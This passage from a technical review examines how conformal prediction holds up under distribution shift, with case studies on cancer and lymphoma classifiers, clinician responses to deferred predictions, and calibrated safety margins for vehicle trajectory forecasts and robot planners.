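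To test the screening of unfamiliar slides, Zhang and colleagues added 631 patients with cancers of other organs. When these made up half of the patients, coverage without screening was 47.8% against a target of 95%. This is close to the expected 47.5%, which is 95% of the lung cancer half, since neither lung cancer label can be right for a tumour from another organ. Screening brought coverage back towards 95%, but catching 99% of the foreign cases also meant rejecting 39% of the genuine lung cases. Zhang and colleagues warn that other kinds of unexpected slides could still get past the threshold, so they added a step that enlarges the prediction sets as the share of foreign slides rises, which sends more cases to pathologists.

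TRUECAM also works for breast, brain and kidney cancer and for a task with 46 cancer classes, according to the Hong Kong university where the project began (PolyU, 2026). The university describes the evaluation as computational experiments, so how pathologists would handle the deferred cases remains untested.

### A lymphoma classifier on outside samples

Conformal prediction can also flag errors without a separate familiarity test. In *Reliable machine learning models in genomic medicine using conformal prediction*, Papangelou, Kyriakidis and colleagues (2025) trained an XGBoost model to classify samples of a common lymphoma into three molecular subtypes by the activity of 20 genes, and applied it to 789 samples from another dataset.

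The model alone misclassified 129 of these samples. The conformal version, with a coverage target of 95%, achieved about 96.7% and flagged 112 of the 129 as uncertain by giving them more than one subtype. About 480 samples received a single label, and 17 of those labels were wrong, an error rate of 3.5% compared with 16% for the model alone.

The conformal version would require many expert reviews, because it flagged about 38% of all samples, or roughly 300. The model had classified about 190 of these correctly, so an expert would review nearly three samples for each error caught. This is still much better than flagging 38% of samples at random, which would catch about 49 of the errors.

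The distribution shift was mild, although Papangelou and colleagues present the result as evidence that the method is robust to such shift. Both datasets came from the same type of laboratory array, and the model's error rate was almost the same on the outside samples (16.35%) as on the original test samples (16.25%). A statistical test still detected a difference between the datasets (p = 0.017), so a system that abstained whenever such a test found a difference would have rejected the entire outside dataset for no benefit.

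### Shifts that familiarity tests miss

Like the weights for covariate shift, a familiarity test depends only on the inputs, so it cannot detect a change in the relation between input and outcome. Suppose COMPOSER accepts 85% of patients and predicts correctly for 90% of those. A new treatment then changes which patients develop sepsis but not their measurements beforehand. Accuracy among accepted patients could fall to 70%, but the test would still accept 85% of patients, so the rejection rate would not reveal the drop.

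Both systems can also miss some changes in the inputs. COMPOSER compares representations, not full records, so a difference that the encoder discards cannot affect the p-value. TRUECAM's screening score depends on the classifier's confidence, so the screening does not flag an out-of-distribution slide that the classifier confidently assigns to one of the two lung cancers.

Prediction sets have a similar limitation because they can contain only the labels the model was trained on. The lymphoma dataset included 278 patients whom earlier researchers had not assigned to any of the three subtypes. The conformal version gave 84 of them (30%) a single subtype. Some of those labels may be useful, but a patient with a fourth, unknown subtype could also receive one.

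Even a test that responds to a shift may not respond enough. *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift* (2026) describes a system that accepted 32% of skin images from its original source, with 97.9% accuracy. On images from another collection, it accepted only 11.5%, but accuracy on those fell to 93.0%. The error rate among accepted images more than tripled, although the system had already become much more selective. (Some of the images it did not accept went to routine specialist review, so not all of them were abstentions.)

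### What clinicians do with deferred cases

Researchers who evaluate abstention often assume that clinicians handle a deferred case as well as they would without an AI system. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 American clinicians. Each read descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure and chose treatments for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, any of which might be present. The first three cases had no AI predictions. For the other six, one group saw all the predictions, while the other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of those likely to be wrong.

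| Predictions likely to be wrong | Correct decisions | Needed treatment not given | Unneeded treatment given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI system | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions eliminated the unneeded treatments they had caused. But clinicians still failed to give a needed treatment in 42% of cases, significantly more often than without AI. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took the deferral as a sign that the disease was absent, even though everyone in that group had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 among those who had, but the study was too small to test this difference.

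The experiment used written cases, and clinicians may be more careful with real patients. But its abstention rule was better than any real one could be, because Jabbour and colleagues used the true diagnoses to withhold every wrong prediction. Only about 11% of the withheld predictions were correct.

Abstention is most dangerous if the deferred patients are the sickest, as they may be when severe illness makes outcomes harder to predict. COMPOSER's results suggest the opposite, since it rejected septic hours less than half as often as non-septic ones. In a typical group, only about 1% of septic patients had all their septic hours rejected. But COMPOSER only issues alerts, so it stays silent both when it rejects an hour and when it classifies one as safe. Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that it was unclear how staff should treat the two differently. They suggested separate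 recommendations for different kinds of indeterminate case, such as ordering more tests when many measurements are missing. They also proposed reviewing the model when the weekly or monthly rejection rate rises.

### Coverage after selecting the confident cases

As the medical-image case showed, patients with a single label can have a much higher error rate than the overall miss rate. With two possible labels and no empty prediction sets, all the misses fall on these patients. If the overall miss rate is α and a share s of patients get a single label, their error rate is

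α / s.

If a system has 95% coverage, gives 40% of patients a single label, and makes all its errors on those patients, then 0.05 / 0.40 = 12.5% of the single labels are wrong. The effect was milder in TRUECAM, where, with a 99% target and no tile filter, 1.9% of the patients given a single diagnosis got the wrong one.

Coverage can also fall below the stated rate for deferred patients when there are more than two labels. Suppose an eye clinic uses prediction sets with 95% coverage for 1,000 patients, so 50 sets miss the true diagnosis. The clinic acts on the 600 most confident predictions, which include 10 of the misses. The other 40 are among the 400 deferred patients, so the doctor who receives these cases gets sets that miss the true diagnosis 10% of the time instead of 5%.

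*Act or Defer* (2026), from Harvard's medical AI research group Zitnik Lab, introduced StratCP, which sets separate guarantees for the two groups. The user first chooses a limit, such as 5%, on the false discovery rate, which is the average share of wrong predictions among the patients on whom the clinic will act. StratCP then uses labelled calibration cases to decide which new predictions are confident enough to act on.

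The usual calculation estimates the error rate among new patients above each confidence cut-off, then picks the loosest cut-off that keeps the estimate within the 5% budget. Suppose there are 999 calibration cases and 200 new patients. At a strict cut-off, 12 calibration cases are above the cut-off and have a wrong prediction. Adding one for the new case gives 13 / 1,000, or 1.3%, so about 2.6 of the 200 new patients should be above the cut-off and have a wrong prediction. If 60 new patients are above it, the estimated error rate among them is 2.6 / 60 = 4.3%, which is within the budget. At a looser cut-off, there might be 29 wrong calibration cases and 90 new patients above it. The same calculation gives 30 / 1,000, or about 6 of the 200 new patients, and an estimated error rate of 6 / 90 = 6.7%, which is too high.

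For deferred patients, StratCP applies the same selection rule to the calibration cases and keeps only those it would also have deferred. It uses these cases to set the threshold for the prediction sets, so that coverage holds among deferred patients.

One task was to predict from tissue slides whether a brain tumour had a mutation in the IDH gene, which helps to determine the diagnosis. With a 5% limit on the error rate, 4.6% of the positive predictions that StratCP selected were wrong, compared with 9.6% for standard conformal prediction. Standard conformal prediction can also be too cautious. In a task with 39 eye conditions, its error rate was 4.0% and the clinic could have acted on an average of 97.5 patients. With StratCP, the error rate was closer to the limit, at 4.8%, and the clinic could have acted on an average of 119.2 patients.

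The budget limits errors among the patients the clinic acts on, but not how many patients it must review. The limit holds only on average, and only if the calibration cases and new patients are exchangeable. StratCP therefore needs expert-labelled cases from the place where it is used, and a hospital that has just received a model from elsewhere doesn't have them yet.

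## Forecasting vehicles that turn with intervals calibrated on straight driving

A hospital can hold back an uncertain prediction and ask a doctor, but a self-driving car in traffic has no time to do this, so its software uses prediction regions directly as safety margins around other road users.

A trajectory forecast takes the last few seconds of a vehicle's movement and predicts where it will be over the next several seconds. With the distance between predicted and actual position as the nonconformity score, split conformal prediction puts a disc around each predicted position. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, describe how a planner can use such discs:

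1. Forecast the position of every nearby road user at each of the next time steps.
2. Put a disc with the calibrated radius around each forecast.
3. Search for the cheapest sequence of steering and speed commands that keeps the car outside every disc, plus a fixed clearance, at the time to which the disc applies.
4. Carry out the first command, then start again with fresh observations.

The plan avoids a collision if every road user stays inside its disc at every time step, so the plan is at least as likely to be safe as this is to happen. If a forecast has five time steps and each disc has 90% coverage on its own, the chance that a road user stays inside all five could be as low as 50%. Rahaman and colleagues therefore divide each error by a typical size for its time step and score each drive by the largest result over all vehicles and time steps. One threshold on this score then gives joint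 coverage for all vehicles and time steps, as long as the traffic resembles the calibration traffic.

### Why the manoeuvre mattered and the city did not

Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, tested prediction intervals on 49,787 trajectories from nuScenes, a public dataset of driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. They used the simplest forecast in common use, which assumes that the vehicle keeps its current speed and heading for six seconds. The score was the forecast's error at the six-second mark. In each of 1,000 repetitions, they drew 1,000 trajectories at random for calibration, with a 90% coverage target, and tested on the rest.

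Without a shift, the average radius was 24.0 m and coverage was 90.1%. The radius is large because small changes in speed add up. A car that accelerates at a gentle 1 metre per second squared for six seconds ends up 18 m beyond its forecast position.

Moving from Boston to Singapore barely changed the errors. Their 90th percentile was 23.9 m in one city and 23.7 m in the other, so a radius calibrated in Boston should cover about 90% of vehicles in Singapore. Calibrating on vehicles that drove straight and testing on vehicles that turned was very different. The 90th percentile of the errors was 20.2 m for straight driving and 29.7 m for turns. With a radius of 20.3 m, coverage of turning vehicles was 66.9%, so the miss rate more than tripled. (The study describes turning as roughly doubling the error, but the 90th percentile, which determines the radius, rose by 47%.)

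The forecast uses only a vehicle's speed and heading, not a map, so it makes no difference that traffic keeps right in Boston and left in Singapore, and a left turn produces the same error as its mirror image. But the forecast assumes that speed and heading stay constant, and a turn breaks that assumption. Suppose a car travels at 5 metres per second, about the speed of a bicycle, and makes a sharp right-angle turn after three seconds. The six-second forecast puts it 30 m ahead, but it is actually 15 m ahead and 15 m to the side. The error is 21.2 m, so even at this low speed the car ends up just outside the disc.

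Long and colleagues call this a covariate shift, but two vehicles with the same speed and heading get the same forecast even if only one is about to turn. To the extent that turns begin after the forecast, the relation between input and outcome has also changed, and weights based on the inputs could not fully restore coverage.

Calibrating on all kinds of driving would still cover too few turning vehicles. Interpolating between the published figures suggests that the 24.0 m radius from the mixed data would cover only about 80% of them. As with the intensive-care patients, the larger, easier-to-predict group mostly determines the shared threshold.

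### A budget for the shift

The repair in the nuScenes experiment comes from *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025). It is a form of robust conformal prediction, in which the designer states in advance how large a shift the intervals must withstand. Here, this shift budget lets a share ρ of the scores move anywhere and the rest move by at most a distance ε. Aolaritei and colleagues prove that such a budget for the raw data translates into one for the scores, so the designer can work with a single list of numbers instead of whole images or traffic scenes.

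Take a budget of 5 m and 5%. It means that we can pair the turning errors with the straight-driving errors so that, in at least 95% of pairs, the two differ by no more than 5 m. If 95% of the straight-driving errors are at most q, then at least 90% of the turning errors are at most q + 5. The radius is therefore

(1 − α + ρ) quantile of the calibration scores + ε.

With a small correction for sample size, this means taking the 953rd smallest of the 1,000 calibration errors instead of the 901st, then adding 5 m. The higher rank raised the radius from 20.3 to 25.2 m, and the extra 5 m brought it to 30.2 m. Coverage of turning vehicles returned to 90.5%.

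If the distance ε is zero, the budget becomes a limit on the total variation distance used in the coverage bound from the first section. A 20.3 m disc covers about 90% of straight-driving vehicles and 67% of turning ones, so the total variation distance is at least 0.23. The formula would then require a quantile above 100%, and the radius would be infinite. A positive ε avoids this because most of the turning errors are only moderately larger than the straight-driving ones.

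The protection enlarges the prediction region by the same amount even when the shift is harmless. With this budget, a car calibrated in Boston would use a radius of at least 28.9 m in Singapore, where 23.7 m would be enough.

### Coverage for the calibration set actually drawn

The 90.5% is an average over calibration sets. A carmaker might install one calibrated radius in every car it sells, so an unlucky calibration set would affect the whole fleet. Even without a shift, only 55.4% of the nuScenes calibration sets gave coverage of at least 90%.

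Long and colleagues therefore also tested the stricter guarantee from the medical-image case, which they call calibration-conditional coverage. They required at least 90% coverage for at least 90% of calibration sets. The table shows the results for turning vehicles, with intervals calibrated only on straight driving.

| Promise | Shift budget | Radius | Average coverage | Calibration sets with at least 90% coverage |
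|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, no allowance for shift | none | 20.3 m | 66.9% | 0% |
| Average | 5 m and 5% | 30.2 m | 90.5% | 65.7% |
| Calibration-conditional | 5 m and 5% | 36.7 m | 96.9% | 100% |
| Calibration-conditional | 8 m only | 31.1 m | 91.8% | 96.6% |

With the same budget, the stronger guarantee increased the radius by 6.5 m, but most of that increase seems avoidable. The formula that gives 36.7 m uses a general inequality that overstates how much chance can distort a calibration set, and it selects the 985th smallest error. The exact calculation, based on the beta distribution from the medical-image case, would select about the 960th. The proof also holds with that rank, and interpolation gives a radius of about 31 m.

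In the last row, the shift was larger than the budget allowed. A budget of 8 m with no exceptions allows no percentile of the errors to rise by more than 8 m, but the 90th percentile rose by 9.5 m. Coverage reached the target only because the same cautious inequality left some slack.

### Who could know the budget beforehand

With a budget of 5 m and 5%, the formula gave a radius of 30.2 m, close to the 29.7 m that the turning errors require. But a designer with enough turning trajectories to choose that budget could have calibrated on them directly. Halving the budget to 2.5 m and 2.5% would have given a radius of about 25 m and, by interpolation, coverage of about 82%.

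Long and colleagues suggest setting the budget from prior knowledge or extra validation data, or trying several values to see how the width changes. They describe estimating the budget from data, while allowing for error in the estimate, as an open problem. In their tests on damaged photographs, a budget chosen to fit the mildest level of noise, blur or fog was too small to maintain the calibration-conditional guarantee at the more severe levels.

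A designer who knows that the calibration data contain no turns can use geometry to estimate how large the errors on turns might be. The designer can't do the same for a kind of traffic that nobody thought of.

Rahaman and colleagues try to reduce the required budget. They assume traffic changes with something the car can observe, such as traffic density or visibility. A generative model, trained on traffic under different conditions, produces synthetic trajectories for the density the car currently observes, and the planner calibrates its discs on those. The budget then has to cover only the difference between synthetic and real traffic. In a simulator, their planner had fewer safety violations than an earlier one with discs calibrated on a fixed dataset. The designer still has to choose a number for the remaining difference, and the method can't adjust to changes that don't affect the observed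 quantity.

### From slow traffic to fast

A second nuScenes experiment had the opposite result. In *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty*, Zhang and Alanwar (2026) trained a neural network to forecast six seconds of movement and calibrated it for 90% coverage on vehicles moving slower than 5 metres per second. Coverage was 89.7% on other slow vehicles and 99.8% on 8,644 faster ones.

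Zhang and Alanwar attribute this to fast vehicles being more predictable, because they tend to follow straighter paths and have fewer options. This may be part of the reason, but the two experiments also used different scores. The constant-speed experiment measured errors in metres, so the radius stayed the same when the vehicles changed. Zhang and Alanwar subtract an allowance for steady drift from the error, then divide by the random variation the network predicts for that vehicle, so their regions grow when the network predicts more variation.

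Suppose calibration on slow traffic gives a threshold of 2. Without the drift allowance, a slow vehicle with a predicted variation of 0.5 m gets a margin of 1 m, and a fast one with a predicted variation of 5 m gets 10 m. If the errors of fast vehicles are only five times as large as those of slow ones, the regions for fast vehicles are twice as wide as they need to be.

The network's output fits this explanation. Its predicted variation was about 94 times as large for fast vehicles as for stationary ones, and the distance between its alternative paths was about 370 times as large, so its predictions for fast vehicles were far more uncertain in metres. Coverage could rise to 99.8% only because the errors for fast vehicles grew more slowly than the margins. Stationary vehicles in the calibration set may have added to the effect. When a parked car with a tiny predicted variation drives off,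 its score is enormous, and enough such cases would raise the threshold for all vehicles.

Zhang and Alanwar conclude that coverage holds when speed changes, but they report this only for intervals calibrated on slow vehicles and tested on fast ones. Nearly all the fast vehicles scored below the threshold calibrated on slow ones. A 90% threshold calibrated on fast vehicles would therefore have been lower and would have covered fewer than 90% of slow vehicles, though how many fewer is unknown.

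Their pedestrian test has a different limitation. They trained on four locations and tested on a fifth, with average coverage of 90.9%, but they calibrated on half of the data from the fifth location. This is local recalibration, as with the blood-cell images, so the result is no evidence that a threshold calibrated at other locations would have worked at a new one.

### What a planner can do with a 30 m margin

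A disc with a radius of 30.2 m is about 60 m across, while a traffic lane is about 3.5 m wide. A planner that had to keep its vehicle outside such a disc could not plan to pass an oncoming car in the next lane six seconds from now. It would have to brake or would find no permitted path. A radius of 36.7 m would enlarge the forbidden area by almost half, from about 2,900 to 4,200 square metres.

The problem is less severe in practice because the planner keeps updating its plan and the discs for the near future are small. When Long and colleagues calibrated each time step separately, the disc's radius grew from about 1 m after half a second to 27 m after six seconds. A planner could mainly use the first few seconds of the forecast.

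Shu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees*, estimated how many seconds of a forecast are usable. They applied the forecaster GameFormer to nuPlan, a dataset with over 1,300 hours of driving, and calibrated separately for four kinds of scenario. This is similar to Mondrian calibration, with scenarios as the groups. Each prediction region consists of one interval along the road and another across it. A forecast counts as covered if, for at least one of GameFormer's alternative paths, the true position is inside that path's region at every step of the eight-second horizon. A forecast remains usable until a risk score, which rises with the width of the intervals, passes a cut-off.

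| Scenario | Coverage, 90% target | Average area, 90% target | Usable time, 90% target | Usable time, 80% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane change | 88.3% | 233 m² | 0.5 s | 0.8 s |
| Intersection | 91.6% | 691 m² | 0.7 s | 1.1 s |
| Roundabout | 92.8% | 118 m² | 1.5 s | 2.5 s |
| Normal driving | 96.9% | 96 m² | 1.0 s | 3.9 s |

Coverage was close to or above the target in every scenario, but harder scenarios needed larger regions. The regions at intersections were about seven times as large as in normal driving. (The scenarios in the roundabout row are actually pick-up and drop-off zones, according to the dataset labels Shu and colleagues list.) With a 90% target, the forecast at an intersection was usable for only 0.7 seconds, less time than a car needs to stop from 10 metres per second. Shu and colleagues therefore prefer the 80% target, although it allows twice as many misses.

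The separate thresholds in the nuScenes experiment would help a car only if it could tell which one to use. A map can show that a vehicle is approaching an intersection, but it is harder to know whether another driver is about to change lanes. The researchers avoided this problem by using the dataset's labels. The calibration and test cases also came from the same dataset, so the results do not show how well the thresholds would work in a new city or in heavier traffic. Shu and colleagues also do not report coverage with one shared threshold, so it is unclear how much the separate thresholds improved coverage.

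### Better forecasters on unfamiliar roads

A forecaster in a real self-driving car would make much smaller errors than the constant-speed rule. *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) compared four well-known forecasters with a small network that uses neither a map nor the movements of other road users. On ordinary test scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, the final error averaged 10.7 m for the small network and 2.3 m for Wayformer, the most accurate model. These figures use the best of six predicted paths in each scene, which a planner cannot identify in advance.

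Their benchmark re-divides about 45,000 Waymo scenes so that the test scenes differ systematically from the training scenes. It reports a miss rate, the share of scenes in which none of the six predicted paths comes within a set distance of the true one. One minus the miss rate is the coverage of six regions of fixed size, which the benchmark does not calibrate. The table gives this coverage for familiar scenes and then for the held-out ones.

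| Forecaster | Many bystanders removed | Safety-critical scenes | Unfamiliar road layouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, no map | 33.2% → 25.3% | 35.7% → 31.3% | 32.3% → 27.7% |
| AutoBot | 62.0% → 49.0% | 57.8% → 55.9% | 62.9% → 59.0% |
| SceneTransformer | 49.5% → 34.1% | 48.8% → 48.6% | 48.8% → 44.7% |
| Wayformer | 58.6% → 46.5% | 62.6% → 62.2% | 54.5% → 50.2% |
| MTR | 60.1% → 49.9% | 56.7% → 58.0% | 59.3% → 56.1% |

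Coverage fell most in the first column, where the held-out scenes were those with the most road users that human annotators had judged irrelevant to the self-driving car. Navarro and colleagues deleted these road users before testing. Ideally, this would not affect the forecasts, but the four larger models' coverage fell by 10 to 15 points. The small network's input never includes other road users, and its coverage still fell by 8 points, so part of the loss must come from the scenes being harder in other ways.

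The finding that the city did not matter needs qualifying, because the held-out roads were simpler than the training roads, mostly long, straight corridors with few crossings. The small network's final error fell by about 5%, while the errors of the four larger models rose by 8% to 37%. A forecaster that has learned from maps and surrounding traffic can therefore lose accuracy in a new place even when the driving there looks easier. But the increase was less than 1 m for each of the four larger models, so they might need a much smaller shift budget than the constant-speed rule.

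Coverage can also hold steady while the forecasts become more dangerous to use, because it counts every miss equally, whether the error leads into an empty lane or into another vehicle. In the safety-critical scenes, other vehicles were more likely to cross the self-driving car's path. The four larger models' coverage changed by less than 2 points, but the share of scenes in which a predicted path came within 0.25 m of another road user's actual path rose by 21% to 45%. For Wayformer, it rose from 5.2% to 6.6%.

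## Planners that change the traffic they were calibrated on

The driving forecasts in the previous case were mostly checked against recorded traffic, in which other drivers do the same thing however wide the car's safety margins are. On the road, drivers respond to the car, so once a planner uses prediction intervals to choose when to brake or give way, the intervals influence the behaviour they forecast.

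Suppose a carmaker collects calibration data with a car that keeps short gaps, and one neighbouring vehicle in ten cuts in front of it. A margin set on these data covers 94% of the vehicles that stay in their lane and 54% of those that cut in, or 90% overall. With this margin, the car leaves longer gaps and yields more readily, so three in ten vehicles now cut in. Overall coverage drops to 82%. This change in traffic is a policy-induced shift, where the policy is the rule the planner uses to turn observations into actions.

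Recalibrating on the new traffic widens the margin, which leads more drivers to cut in. Whether the margin settles depends on how strongly drivers respond. Suppose a car using a margin of r metres needs a margin of 2 + 0.5r metres to cover 90% of the vehicles around it. Calibrating on data collected with no margin gives 2 m, and recalibrating on data collected at 2 m gives 3 m. Later rounds give 3.5 m, 3.75 m and so on towards 4 m, where the margin in use equals the margin needed. Every earlier margin is too narrow for the traffic it produces. If each metre of margin added 1.2 m to the requirement instead of 0.5 m, the rounds would give 2, 4.4 and 7.3 m, and the margin would grow without limit.

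Early planning methods did not account for this loop. In 2022, Lars Lindemann and colleagues proposed one that later studies use as a baseline. Like the planners in the previous case, it keeps the car outside calibrated discs. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues point out in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) that the 2022 method's safety guarantee assumes other road users' movements do not depend on the car's.

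### A robot among chairs

The loop can arise even when nothing reacts to the robot, because the planner determines where the robot looks from. In *Perceive With Confidence*, Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024) simulated a four-legged robot crossing a room containing one to five chairs. A pretrained detector drew a box around each chair, calibration enlarged the boxes, and the planner routed the robot only through space it treated as free. A run had a missed detection if any part of a chair was in that space at any time.

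Dixit and colleagues compared two kinds of calibration, both with a tolerated miss rate of 15%. The first averaged over 400 rooms and over viewpoints within each room, and enlarged the boxes by 5 cm on each side. The second found, for each room, the smallest enlargement that covered the visible chairs from all of 2,000 sampled positions, then set a threshold across the 400 rooms, which enlarged the boxes by 75 cm. Because a single bad viewpoint counts against the whole room, the second guarantee does not depend on the robot's route among the sampled positions.

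They then raised one planner setting, the weight on the distance still to go, from 1 to 10.

| Calibration | Planner weight | Missed detections | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average viewpoint | 1 | 54% | 14% |
| Average viewpoint | 10 | 64% | 2% |
| Worst viewpoint | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Worst viewpoint | 10 | 2% | 0% |

With the higher weight, the robot moved to positions less like those in the calibration data. Under average-viewpoint calibration, misses became more common and collisions much rarer. Dixit and colleagues say the experiment shows that a larger shift leads to more collisions, but their figures show the opposite. With 100 rooms per setting, the rise in misses could be due to chance, but the fall in collisions probably is not.

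A miss is necessary for a collision but not sufficient, so the two measures can diverge. The planner keeps the robot outside the boxes, so the robot can hit only a chair that the boxes fail to cover. About one in four runs with a miss ended in a collision at a weight of 1, compared with one in 32 at a weight of 10. Many misses are presumably chair corners that stick out of a box somewhere the robot never goes, and a robot that heads more directly for its goal may pass fewer of them. Coverage therefore gives an upper bound on the collision rate but does not show how far below it the true rate is. The bound is also high by road safety standards, since a 90% guarantee permits a collision in one run out of ten.

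Much of the first method's 54% miss rate probably comes from combining several views, not from the loop. The method allows a 15% miss rate per view, so a robot that takes five independent views has a 56% chance of at least one miss. Each miss is permanent because the map marks a spot as free once any view shows it as free. The same rule helps worst-viewpoint calibration, because if every enlarged box contains the chair, so does their overlap, which shrinks quickly as the robot moves.

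On a real robot in 30 arrangements of chairs, worst-viewpoint calibration avoided collisions in 90% of trials, above the guaranteed 85%. With average-viewpoint calibration, the robot had a missed detection in every trial and hit a chair in half of them. The chairs did not move, so to extend the approach to traffic, a designer would have to take the worst case over drivers' reactions as well as viewpoints.

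### Recalibrating until the loop settles

Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, deal with moving agents by running the loop on purpose:

1. Drive with no margin and record 250 encounters.
2. Calibrate a margin for each step of the forecast, using the largest error in each encounter as the score.
3. Move most of the way (80% or 90%) from the old margin to the new one, to damp swings.
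4. Drive with the result, record 250 new encounters and repeat until the margin barely changes.

The tests used simulated vehicles that cross a circular area towards goals on the far side. In the two-vehicle test, only one vehicle used margins, and the tolerated miss rate was 15%. In the three-vehicle test, all three did, and the rate was 10%. For two vehicles, the table shows a version with a fixed forecaster. For three, it shows a version that also retrained the forecaster each round.

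| Round | Two vehicles: misses | Two vehicles: collisions | Three vehicles: misses | Three vehicles: collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 71.3% | 5.8% |
| 2 | 16.6% | 6.5% | 26.8% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 12.3% | 2.5% | 12.3% | 0.0% |
| 4 | 12.4% | 0.5% | 7.1% | 0.0% |

The first margin was far too wide for two vehicles and far too narrow for three. A baseline that calibrated once, on 1,000 encounters, had the same problem. With two vehicles, it missed only 0.3% of positions, but the vehicles sometimes blocked each other and never reached their goals. With three, it missed 40.4%. The direction of the error was hard to foresee, so calibrating once and adding a small safety margin is risky.

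The guarantee applies only once the loop has settled, so it would not have covered the round with 71% misses. The loop may also never settle. Binny and Dixit prove that it does if the product of two sensitivities is below one: how much the margin changes when the traffic changes, and how much the traffic changes when the margin does. They argue that the first is at most one under mild conditions. That holds if every error changes only slightly, but they measure change in the traffic by an average, and a percentile can jump when a few errors change a lot. Suppose 91% of errors are 1 m and 9% are 10 m, so the 90th percentile is 1 m. If another 2% of errors grow to 10 m, the average error rises by 0.18 m and the 90th percentile rises by 9 m.

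In one simulation, with three vehicles and a fixed forecaster, the margins did not settle. The procedure met its stopping rule after four rounds, with 11.0% misses against the tolerated 10%, but the margins started to change again when Binny and Dixit ran more rounds.

The first step, driving without margins, would be unacceptable on real roads because it led to collisions in 43% of the two-vehicle runs. A developer would have to run the early rounds in a simulator, and the margin would then settle at the value that suits simulated drivers. In these tests the other vehicles used the same kind of controller as the car, unlike human drivers. Even zero collisions in 200 runs is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a collision rate as high as one in 67 runs. Binny and Dixit leave tests on physical robots to future work.

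### Changing the plan in bounded steps

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues want each deployed plan to be safe, including the first. They start with a radius wide enough for any plan the car might follow, then shrink it gradually. In each round the car repeats the same encounter many times, and calibration on the new trajectories gives the radius q that the current plan needs. The next plan needs an allowance for how people will react to the change:

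1. If the car's commands change by some amount, other people's positions change by at most β times that amount.
2. If the radius changes by some amount, the planner's commands change by at most L times that amount.
3. Moving from radius r to a new radius r′ can therefore raise the forecast errors by at most κ|r′ − r|, where κ = βL.

The new radius must be at least q + κ|r′ − r|. When q is smaller than r, the smallest radius that meets this condition is

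r′ = (q + κr) / (1 + κ),

a weighted average of the old radius and the newly calibrated one. When q is larger, the radius has to grow to (q − κr) / (1 − κ), which requires κ to be below one.

Suppose that pedestrians step aside when a car passes close to them, so that a car using radius r needs a radius of 6 − 0.5r metres. Calibration at 8 m shows that 2 m would have been enough. But a planner that adopted 2 m would pass much closer, pedestrians would step aside, and it would need 5 m. With κ = 0.5, the formula gives (2 + 0.5 × 8) / (1 + 0.5) = 4 m, which is the radius a car using 4 m needs. If the designer had assumed κ = 0.2, the formula would have given 3 m, and the car would have needed 4.5 m.

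A simulation with one car and one pedestrian showed the same pattern. The forecast did not account for the pedestrian's tendency to move away from the car. Each round had 1,000 repetitions, and the coverage target was 90%. The bounded updates shrank the radius to about 0.78 in the simulator's units and kept coverage at the target throughout. When the planner adopted each newly calibrated radius directly, coverage fell to almost zero in the early rounds and recovered after the radius stabilised. A radius calibrated only once stayed near 0.54 and gave coverage near zero.

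This guarantee holds after every update, but each update has its own 5% chance that an unlucky calibration set invalidates it. Over 19 updates those chances could add up to 95%, so the proof offers very little assurance that every update was safe. A designer could demand more confidence per update, but that would require wider radii or more repetitions.

Finding a valid κ is harder. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues give a formula for β, but it multiplies worst cases over every time step. In their pedestrian simulation, even if the car and pedestrian never come closer than the required 0.8 units, the formula implies that changing the car's velocity by 1 unit per second could move the pedestrian by about 190 units, when the simulated pedestrian can be pushed at most 5 units off course in the whole run. They acknowledge that the bound can be far too cautious and suggest estimating the sensitivities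 from trials at several radii, but the guarantee then depends on those estimates.

In a second simulation, one quadcopter flew among five others. The radius shrank from 8 m to about 1 m in five updates, coverage stayed above 90% and there were no collisions. But there were no collisions with the simpler update rules either. The test was easy because the other quadcopters had learned to avoid everyone, so they reacted little to the change of plan. The simulation used κ = 0.6, while the proof that the radius converges requires κ below one third. The safety argument does not need that condition.

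This method requires the same car to meet the same situation hundreds of times per update, with people whose intentions vary at random but whose way of reacting stays the same. No road test provides that repetition. The theory also treats a plan as a list of commands fixed in advance, whereas a car in traffic replans constantly.

### A separate margin for each kind of situation

*Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) avoids recalibration. Its forecaster takes the car's planned commands as an input, so it can predict that a pedestrian will slow down for one plan and walk on for another. If pedestrians respond to the same situation in the same way whatever policy led to it, a new policy changes only how often each situation occurs, which is covariate shift.

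They divide the possible inputs into small regions and calibrate each one separately, as in Mondrian calibration. A new policy may still favour one corner of a region, so they assume that the error distribution changes only gradually within it. If two inputs are a distance d apart, the total variation distance between their error distributions is at most Λd, for some constant Λ. In a region of diameter D, the shift can then be no larger than ΛD, and the margin becomes the

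(1 − α + ΛD) quantile of the region's calibration errors.

This is a shift budget like the one for turning vehicles, except that the size of the region determines it. With a 90% target and ΛD = 0.04, the margin is the 94th percentile. If ΛD reaches 0.10, no finite margin has a guarantee, so the regions must be small.

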